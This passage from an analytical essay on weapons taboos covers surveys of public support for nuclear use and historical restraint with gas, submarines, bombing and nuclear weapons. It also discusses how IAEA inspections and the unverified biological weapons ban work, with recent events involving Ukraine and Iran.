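These results show that many Americans, though not necessarily all, have no nuclear taboo. About 70 percent of all choices in Slovic's experiment were for continuing the ground war, and many respondents explained that nuclear weapons or killing civilians were simply wrong. Even with 40,000 American lives at stake, half rejected the smaller strike. Support was lower than in 2015, but this does not prove that the taboo has grown stronger, because the two samples are not comparable. Slovic and colleagues recruited paid volunteers from an online platform, with equal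 numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

The pattern extends beyond Americans. Goddard and Larkin report that follow-up work found similar results in Britain, France and Israel, where people also preferred conventional weapons if these worked as well, and became less willing to strike as civilian deaths rose. Joshua Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, found that between 37 and 54 percent of respondents in the United States and India supported nuclear use even when a foreign country would carry it out. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, so the surveys did not test the effect of fearing nuclear retaliation. In Russia, the Peace Research Center Prague found that approval of nuclear use against NATO had not changed significantly since the invasion of Ukraine. Its researchers suggest that talk of nuclear strikes raised approval by making the idea seem more normal, while fear of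 NATO's retaliation lowered it.

Fewer experiments have studied other weapons. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (2022), Blair, Chu and Schwartz measured Americans' views indirectly by asking how many statements on a list they agreed with. Between 10 and 17 percent supported using chemical weapons but would deny it if asked directly. For these people, the norm works through concern for reputation rather than conscience. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American troops, much as they did with nuclear weapons.

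Some arguments change people's minds more than others. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with reminders of the rules against attacking civilians, and support fell. But people in a real crisis would hear both sides. In a 2025 article described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino paired arguments for a nuclear strike with arguments against one, and most of the effects largely disappeared. The exception was the warning that an American strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. Fear of reciprocity therefore seems to restrain the American public more than stigma does.

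### What the surveys can show about leaders

The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering launching a nuclear weapon during a war. This undermines the part of Tannenwald's theory in which leaders hold back because they expect a public outcry, but not the part in which leaders themselves find the bomb unthinkable. Leaders may also hold back because they wrongly expect an outcry.

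In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) argues that officials and the public differ because most people seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. If so, respondents may be making up their minds on the spot. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the experiments use invented stories that lack the political stakes of a real decision. In a real crisis, prominent people would speak out against a strike. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, offered no opinion in Sagan's stories. Sagan himself warned against applying the results to North Korea, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

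Officials seem to pay some attention to public opinion. Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Marek Vranka and Stephen Herzog tested this in a 2025 article, which PRCP discusses in its *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article “Atomic Responsiveness”*. They asked British members of parliament, and government employees in Britain and the United States, to imagine advising their leader after an Iranian chemical attack on their troops. Some read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 percent opposed one. Those who read of public support were significantly more willing to recommend a nuclear strike. When the scenario was a North Korean nuclear attack, the polls influenced only the British government employees. Public opinion may therefore matter most in decisions to use nuclear weapons first, which the taboo is supposed to prevent.

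### A taboo on weapons nobody needed?

A skeptic can accept all of this and still doubt that stigma does much. Perhaps governments condemn weapons only until they need them. Watts opens his study with a remark the American naval officer Alfred Mahan made at the Hague in 1899, that people had always called new weapons barbarous and armies had eventually adopted them anyway. The crossbow and the submarine fit this pattern. The surveys also offer some support for the skeptic's view, since aversion to nuclear weapons faded as the weapons became more useful.

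Price replies that Mahan's rule makes the history of gas harder to explain. People called gas barbarous, and armies adopted it on a huge scale in the First World War, as Mahan would have expected. But the stigma survived, and most armies later did not use gas. Anyone who says they must have found it useless is inferring the weapon's value from the restraint, which is the circular argument described earlier.

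There is also direct evidence that officials regarded the nuclear taboo as an obstacle. According to the minutes of an American National Security Council meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They would hardly have cared about the taboo if they had no wish to use the weapons. The minutes also show that neither man shared the taboo, so at that time it restrained them through the political damage that breaking it would cause.

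The skeptic could answer that a weapon's usefulness includes the political consequences of using it, so a bomb that helps a state win a battle is still a poor weapon if using it loses the state an alliance. That may be true, and it supports the view that stigma holds states back. If a weapon is worth less because people abhor it, then its value depends on the stigma, and no study of its range or explosive power could have predicted whether states would use it.

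## Whether states have held back from useful weapons in war

States may give up a weapon because it isn't useful or because people find it repugnant. Either reason could explain why they give up a useless weapon that people hate, so we can tell the two apart only by looking at weapons that are useful in war and still repugnant. Gas, submarines, bombers and nuclear weapons have all come close to meeting both conditions at some point since 1914.

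Checking compliance matters less for limits on using weapons than for limits on stockpiling them, because victims usually notice when an army bombs a city or gases a trench. If competition alone decided which weapons states used, each side would soon adopt any weapon that gave its enemy an edge.

| Case | If usefulness decides | If moral aversion decides | If fear of reprisal in kind decides | What happened |
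|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1914–18 | Use, if it might break the stalemate | No use | Use, if the enemy cannot reply quickly | Both sides used it |
| Gas between Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Use by a side facing defeat | No use | No use | Neither used it |
| Gas against enemies who have none | Use, if they lack masks | No use | Use | Use in several wars |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | Use | No use | Use by the side with less shipping to lose | Use in both world wars |
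| Bombing of cities, 1939–45 | Use, because air staffs thought it could win wars | No use | Use against Poland, but not between Britain and Germany | Use against Poland at once, and between Britain and Germany from 1940 |
| Nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam | Disputed | No use | Use, unless the enemy's allies would reply | No use |

### Gas in the First World War

France had openly developed tear gas grenades before 1914, and its police had used them to catch a gang of bank robbers. The French army tried them in August 1914 but gave up on them because the gas dispersed in the open air. Germany did not want to miss out on a valuable weapon, so it began its own experiments. In October it fired 3,000 projectiles filled with an irritant at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the gas turned to liquid in the cold.

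On April 22, 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine toward the Allied trenches. Scharre and Lamberth report that the attack killed or injured 6,000 French troops and caused mass panic. The Germans failed to exploit the gap in the Allied line, partly because their own soldiers hesitated to walk into the gas. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the 1899 declaration covered only gas in projectiles. That was true, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice. By Price's test, this excuse is evidence that a norm existed, even though it didn't restrain anyone.

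Britain released chlorine at Loos five months later, and some of it blew back over British lines. By the end of the war the two sides had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. This closely resembles Alexander's trap, because each side matched the other and both ended up fighting in masks.

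Usefulness can explain the German decision to use gas in 1915 only if it means expected usefulness, because nobody yet knew what gas could do. Germany badly wanted to break the stalemate and feared that France would use gas first. Mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have made that fear worse. A government may find an untested weapon more tempting than one whose limits it knows, which could partly explain Watts's finding that novelty sometimes makes a weapon harder to ban.

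### Why gas stayed in storage after 1939

Many states joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas first, so it prohibited them only from using gas first.

When the Second World War began, all the major powers had chemical weapons. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Apart from a few incidents in Poland, they did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, even while destroying each other's cities.

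Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference from 1915 was that governments now knew gas would not change the outcome. In their account, Britain planned to use explosives against a German landing and save gas for ports the Germans had captured, where dockworkers would have no protection. But General Alan Brooke, who took command of Britain's home forces in July 1940, later wrote that he had fully intended to spray mustard gas on the beaches. Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether Britain would have kept its promise.

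In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study drenching German cities with gas and told them it was absurd to bring morality into the question. Their planners advised against it because Germany could retaliate against British civilians and the Allied troops in Normandy, and because they doubted that gas would be decisive. Both concerns contributed to the decision not to use gas, but moral aversion did not, at least for Churchill.

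Germany comes closest to a counterexample to the view that states give up only weapons they can spare. By early 1945 it was plainly losing, yet it never used its thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have. Its leaders can hardly have had moral scruples, since they were murdering millions of people, many of them in gas chambers. They did have reason to fear retaliation, because they suspected, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents too, and Allied bombers could reach any German city.

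Fear of reprisal explains why Germany did not use tabun better than the weapon's limited usefulness does, because it applies both in 1943 and later in the war. It is partly true that tabun was of little use to an army that relied on horses and had lost control of the air, but this was less true in 1943, when Germany already had the weapon and was retreating in the east.

Some evidence suggests real American aversion to gas. President Roosevelt loathed it and declared publicly in 1943 that the United States would not use it first. The United States still did not use gas in 1945, when Japan could do little to retaliate and American troops were dying in large numbers trying to clear caves and bunkers on Pacific islands. But American planners considered using it in an invasion of Japan after Roosevelt's death, so his aversion was not a settled national taboo.

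### Enemies who could not reply

States did use gas against enemies who had none. Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol, but in 1935 and 1936 its aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. When the evidence became hard to deny, the Italian government called the attacks reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities. Japan used gas in China, which also could not retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth describe the amounts as small, but Chinese accounts list well over a thousand attacks. Japan never used gas on that scale against American forces.

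During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops and, in 1988, against the Kurdish town of Halabja, where they killed thousands of civilians. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used chemical weapons extensively, but the evidence for Iranian use is much weaker. Syria's government used sarin, a nerve agent, near Damascus in 2013. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, but continued to use chemical weapons.

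These cases fit both the fear of reprisal and the usefulness view, because countries without gas usually lack masks and protective suits too, and gas works best against people who have neither. Iraq's behavior in 1991 helps to separate the two explanations. Iraq had plenty of gas when it fought the American-led coalition in Kuwait, but did not use it. The coalition's soldiers had good protective equipment, so gas may have seemed pointless on the battlefield. But Iraq also fired about forty missiles at Israeli cities, where gas would have spread terror among civilians, and all of them carried ordinary explosives. The United States had warned Iraq of severe retaliation, and Iraqi leaders believed that Israel had nuclear weapons. The same government had gassed Iranians and Kurds three years earlier, so moral objections do not explain its restraint.

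The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans production and possession as well as use. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco argues that inspectors and near-universal condemnation turned a partial ban into a taboo. Members who honor the treaty can no longer retaliate with gas, so they have to rely on stigma, inspection and other kinds of punishment.

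### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine is in this position, since it has no declared chemical weapons and the convention forbids it to make any. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim that Russian forces have used tear gas and other toxic chemicals at the front more than 14,000 times since 2022, which would be about eight times a day. Troops needed medical attention in 3,000 of these incidents, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

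Independent laboratories have confirmed a few cases. In February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka shot at a small drone about 30 meters from their position, and it crashed carrying two grenades. The OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, said in its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) that two laboratories working separately found CS, a common tear gas, in both grenades and in nearby soil and plants.

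Identifying who used the gas has taken longer. In November 2026, Ukraine sent the treaty's 193 members a report on a September 2024 attack. Its investigators had found a video of the grenade drop on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Meduza describes this as the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

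Dutch and German intelligence agencies make the more serious accusation that Russian troops also drop chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in light bulbs and empty bottles hung from drones. In Reuters' *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025), the agencies say the gas drives Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches so that the Russians can shoot them. The Dutch minister linked at least three deaths to chemical weapons.

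If these findings are right, gas has become useful again because cheap drones can deliver it to a single trench. That supports the usefulness view, and Ukraine's inability to reply in kind supports the reciprocity view. Stigma has not stopped the attacks, but it has had some effect. Russia denies them, and no one has produced evidence that it has used nerve agents at the front. In November 2026, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, receiving 46 votes, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026).

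Tear gas also blurs Schelling's simple line of "no gas". The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use it on crowds, so a government can lawfully hold large supplies. American troops used CS, a tear gas, in Vietnam to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers, and the US government argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. The convention later banned tear gas as a method of warfare, but a soldier may still see using a tear gas grenade as a minor offense.

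### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning. But it had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink it only in certain circumstances and after getting the crew to safety. Surface ships could follow this rule, but submarines could not do so safely. A submarine relies on stealth and is easy to destroy once it surfaces. It also has no room for another ship's crew and no spare sailors to take over a captured vessel.

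German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. Britain had started arming its merchant ships in 1913, and the government told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive. It instructed captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously chasing them with hostile intent, even if it had not attacked. It also instructed them to ram surfaced submarines.

Foreign outrage restrained a useful weapon, the German submarine, for much of two years during the First World War. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink ships around the British Isles without warning. In May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. American protests led Germany to restrict its attacks on passenger ships that August, and periods of attack and restraint alternated until January 1917. Germany then removed the limits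 because it hoped to break the stalemate and judged victory worth the damage abroad. The United States declared war in April.

Britain proposed banning submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 only repeated the old rule about warning merchant ships, which Germany accepted in 1936.

On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rule. That evening a German captain mistook the passenger liner *Athenia* for an armed ship and sank it, killing more than a hundred people. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that sailed without lights near Britain or used their radios when stopped. Britain was again arming its merchant ships, and even an unarmed freighter served partly as a naval scout because its radio call could bring a warship. By August 1940 Germany had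 declared a total blockade of Britain. The United States had gone to war over this practice in 1917, but a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

The usefulness view explains this case very well. Submarine attacks on merchant ships threatened Britain's food supply and later crippled Japan's economy, and no other weapon available to Germany could have done as much. Fear of reprisal also predicts the collapse of restraint, because Germany had far less overseas trade for British submarines to attack. Moral aversion fails badly as an explanation, since restraint collapsed despite a clear rule and strong stigma after the *Lusitania*. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could have agreed to use submarines only against warships. Such a rule would have been simple enough, but it would have meant giving up the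 weapon's most valuable use.

Even the threat of punishment after the war was weak. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American and British navies had done much the same.

### Bombing from the air

The 1899 ban on dropping bombs from balloons did not prevent air raids in the First World War. A month into the war, a German airship attacked the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later carried out 51 airship raids and 27 airplane raids on Britain. The raids killed about 1,400 people, far fewer than the 700,000 soldiers Britain lost, but they terrified Londoners.

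Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect. Air planners in Britain and the United States came to believe that attacks on cities could end a war quickly. They valued bombing for what they imagined it would do, as armies had valued gas in 1915.

Before the Second World War, governments tried to limit bombing. Rules drafted in 1923 would have forbidden raids meant to terrorize civilians but allowed the bombing of towns near the front if the military target was important enough. No government formally adopted them. When war began in September 1939, Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, but Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, arguing that the city had defenses and was therefore a lawful target.

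Germany treated Britain much more carefully than Poland. Hitler told his forces not to provoke an air war, and at first Britain attacked German ships but no targets on land. Poland managed only one air attack on Germany, whereas Britain had a large bomber force. This contrast is strong evidence that Germany held back because it feared reprisal, since its government, aircraft and morals were the same in both cases.

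That restraint broke down in stages. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers put the number at 30,000. Britain responded by bombing oil plants, railways and factories in German cities. British crews could seldom hit such targets, so many of their bombs fell on homes. Germany made small raids in return, still against military targets, and only Hitler could order attacks on civilians. On August 24 several German bombers got lost at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler promised in a speech to eradicate British cities, and in September Germany began the months of raids known as the Blitz.

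Scharre and Lamberth conclude that accident, miscalculation and anger caused the escalation, and that neither government chose it. This is persuasive for the summer of 1940 but not for what followed. In 1941 a British study found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had dropped their bombs within five miles of it. In February 1942 the British government made a considered decision to concentrate its bombing on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. By the end of the war, bombing had killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain and several hundred thousand in Germany.

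Britain and Germany could both retaliate with gas as well as with bombs, so fear of reprisal alone cannot explain why the limit on gas held and the limit on bombing failed. Part of the reason is that the limit on gas ruled out any use, while the limit on bombing allowed some raids, so each government had to guess whether a bomb that hit a house was a mistake. Commanders could also keep gas in guarded depots, while bomber crews made their own decisions over a dark city. The threat of retaliation protected the limit on gas, but once bombing mistakes happened, retaliation made the bombing worse because each side thought it was only answering the other.

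The usefulness view can also explain this, since Legro found that bombing mattered far more to British planners than gas did. But bombing did not break civilian morale in either country, so the governments were acting on a mistaken estimate of its value.

### Nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of reprisal is enough to explain this between nuclear powers, so the informative cases are wars in which only one side had the bomb. The United States fought China and North Korea to a stalemate and lost to North Vietnam, without using nuclear weapons in either war.

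Tannenwald's account of the Korean War stresses the political reaction that American leaders expected. Good evidence supports this. On November 30, 1950, President Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was so alarmed that he flew to Washington within days.

Skeptics say the United States had military reasons not to use atomic bombs in Korea. It had only a few hundred and wanted to keep them for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Chinese troops were dispersed in the mountains, where a bomb might have killed few of them, and a disappointing strike would have made the weapon less frightening. The Soviet Union, which had tested its own bomb in 1949, might also have attacked the crowded Korean ports that supplied the American army.

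Eisenhower's government was more willing than Truman's to use the bomb in Korea. In May 1953 his National Security Council endorsed a plan to widen the war with atomic weapons if the truce talks failed. The armistice came in July, so the United States may have held back only because the war ended. This makes Korea weaker evidence of a taboo against using nuclear weapons than it first appears.

Vietnam is a better test, because the war lasted much longer and the stockpile was by then enormous. In 1967 four scientists who advised the Pentagon reported that tactical nuclear weapons would bring little military advantage there. They warned that American bases would be highly vulnerable if the Soviet Union or China supplied such weapons to the guerrillas. The report supports both the view that states hold back when a weapon is not useful and the view that they hold back for fear of reprisal. But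 the physicist Freeman Dyson, one of the four, had wanted the study because casual talk of using nuclear weapons alarmed him. An official who finds a weapon abhorrent may still argue against it in purely military terms, because those persuade generals.

Some commanders disagreed with the scientists. In early 1968, while North Vietnamese troops besieged the American base at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland secretly began planning for the possible use of nuclear weapons. He later wrote that few civilians lived nearby and that it was a mistake not to consider the option. President Johnson stopped the planning, partly for fear of bringing China into the war. In 1972 President Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use a nuclear bomb than the measures they were discussing, but Kissinger said that would be too much.

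The records show that at least one commander thought nuclear weapons would be useful, and that two presidents did not use them in a war their country was losing. This counts against the simplest form of the usefulness view. Stigma may not have been the only reason for their restraint, because North Vietnam had two nuclear-armed allies. Nixon was evidently willing to consider using the bomb, so if a taboo restrained him, it did so through the reactions he expected from others.

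Countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them. China attacked American troops in 1950, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Their leaders must have thought a nuclear reply unlikely. They may have been counting on a taboo against using nuclear weapons, or just on the bomb being a poor weapon for that kind of war.

### How much so few cases can show

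There are fewer independent cases than there seem to be. The best evidence on gas, submarines and bombing comes largely from one war and a few governments, whose decisions affected each other. For example, Britain may have had less reason to use gas because it was already burning cities with ordinary bombs. The number of cases also depends on what we treat as one case, since gas could count as a single success for restraint with some violations or as eight wars with different results.

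The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 percent in every year since then, the chance of reaching 2026 without it would still have been 44 percent. Even at 3.6 percent a year, it would have been about one in twenty. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are therefore strong evidence against a high annual risk, but they could reflect either a firm taboo or a modest risk and good luck.

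Comparing how one government treated different enemies is more informative than counting the successes and failures of restraint. Germany bombed Warsaw while it was still sparing London, and Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers but not the coalition's. In each pair, the leaders and the weapon were the same but the enemies differed in their power to retaliate, and the government held back only from the enemy that could hurt it. But both governments were dictatorships that cared little about opinion at home, so these comparisons are a poor guide to how much stigma restrains a democracy.

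## Whether civilian uses make a ban impossible to check

Enforcing a ban on owning a weapon means detecting weapons that nobody has used yet. This is hardest where civilian work looks like weapons work, as it does in nuclear technology and biology. In 1968 governments agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons altogether. Inspectors check compliance with the nuclear agreement in most of the countries that joined it, but nobody checks compliance with the biological one.

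### One plant for reactors and bombs

Most power reactors and many bombs depend on the same kind of atom, uranium-235, which makes up about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium. An enrichment plant raises that share by removing other uranium atoms, usually in centrifuges. Typical reactor fuel is 4 or 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent.

Reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade uranium than these figures suggest. Starting with 140 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 118 to reach 4.5 percent and only 21 more to reach 90 percent. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a country that has made reactor fuel has done almost two-thirds of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. A country that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has done more than 95 percent of it.

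Plutonium, the other material for bombs, forms inside reactors as they run. A reprocessing plant can separate it from used fuel for use in new fuel or weapons. The US State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most developed peaceful programs would also be the closest to a bomb.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore restricts nuclear weapons but leaves civilian nuclear plants legal. The five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promised to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognizes their right to civilian nuclear energy. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.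 India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

### How the inspections work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the checking. A country first gives the agency a list of its nuclear material and the designs of the plants that hold it. Plant operators record every shipment and every batch they process, and the government reports the totals. Inspectors then count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples. They also leave seals and cameras so they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

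The accounts should balance. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships out 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors find 510, the missing 10 may be stuck in pipes or reflect measurement errors, or someone may have taken them. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

This method works less well in very large plants. A big reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. In such plants the agency has to rely more on cameras and continuous monitoring.

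If inspectors find a serious problem, the agency's 35-nation board can declare the country in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. The council then decides how to respond, and any of the five recognized nuclear powers can veto action.

### Why states let inspectors in

Nuclear technology was largely separate from other activities, so inspections put few other secrets at risk. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any wider military danger. They also saw that inspections could convince the Soviet government that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

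Governments also limited what inspectors could see. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, routine inspections covered only the material a country had declared, and only at agreed points in each plant.

The treaty's inequality probably helped as well. The five nuclear powers did not have to open their weapons programs, so they risked less than other countries even though they had more to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and they submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, during the Vietnam War. Both also pressured their allies. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States pushed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French reprocessing plant.

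### Cheating in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found the declared fuel in place. They had no right to look around freely, and Iraqi scientists were secretly working on enrichment in other buildings at the center. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also started a crash effort to make one bomb from the uranium in its inspected reactor fuel. The war interrupted this attempt at breakout, and the agency learned the program's full size only after Iraq's defeat.

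In response, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must give inspectors more information and let them visit undeclared sites at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for traces of enriched uranium. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline it.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

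The two failures had different causes. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret program, but they caught North Korea's false declaration within months. Better inspections would not have solved the problem in North Korea, because other governments could not find a punishment that would stop the program without risking a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul.

### Does the treaty change what states do?

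President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain little of the difference, because countries that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out of it.

Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders can be misleading. Suppose 80 of 100 countries each have a 1 percent chance of starting a weapons program, and the other 20 each have a 30 percent chance. If the 80 join the treaty and the 20 stay out, outsiders will be thirty times as likely as members to start a program, even if the treaty has no effect. Researchers call this problem self-selection.

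Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for it in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to bind itself, then compared members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but the method cannot correct for motives missing from the data, such as a leader's private wish for a bomb.

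Other studies give reasons for caution. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that treaty members were less likely to start weapons programs, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation worldwide. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested how well the usual explanations held up and whether they could predict new cases, and found that few were reliable. Explanations are hard to test mainly because only a few dozen countries have ever worked toward a bomb.

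Later studies differ on why members hold back. Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that American sanctions, which Congress wrote into law in the late 1970s, deterred countries that depended on the United States. Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), gives the treaty itself more credit and argues that members are more likely to break it when others have recently done so. Both may be right, since inspectors can supply the evidence that justifies sanctions.

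### Iran since the bombing

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018 anyway because President Trump thought its terms were too weak, and Iran later went far beyond the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) cites the agency's figure of 440.9 kilograms, enriched up to 60 percent. That would contain roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough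 for about ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it for a year and a half.

A solution seemed close in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war that had resumed that February (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the UN nuclear agency, indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but the Iranian government said this would happen only after a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). By September, lawmakers were pushing a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of them said the treaty would bring Iran "nothing but losses" (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026).

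In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the agency to protect the information inspectors gathered. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that inspectors were ready to return and faced no technical obstacle.

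Iran may be using these complaints as an excuse to hide its uranium, but they also fit the transparency–security trade-off. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the 2025 war, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. They still do not know exactly where the plant is. They would need its location to inspect it, and an air force planning another attack would want the same information. Nuclear inspections reveal little of military value only as long as nobody plans to bomb the nuclear sites.

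The quarrel has also affected the wider treaty, whose members ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed statement in May 2026. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities.

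### A ban without inspectors

Inspectors could not keep the same kind of accounts for microbes. Uranium does not multiply, so what a country has in January limits what it can have in December. A bacterial culture that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in 20 hours if it has enough nutrients. An inspector who finds one vial in a freezer therefore learns very little about how much the laboratory could have by next week. Inspecting the equipment does not help much either, because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

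The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or keeping biological agents in types and amounts that peaceful purposes do not justify. So whether an agent is legal can depend on what its owner intends to do with it. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

The difficulty of checking was only one reason for leaving out inspections. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. American officials considered them slow and unpredictable, and the United States could threaten a nuclear response to a biological attack. It also had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that could let poorer countries kill on a huge scale. Because the American government had already decided to do without the weapons, it could accept a ban it had no way to verify. The Soviet government, which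 had long resisted foreign inspectors, did not object to omitting inspections.

However, biological weapons were not obviously useless. American trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that a cloud of germs could infect animals over a very large area.

### The Soviet program

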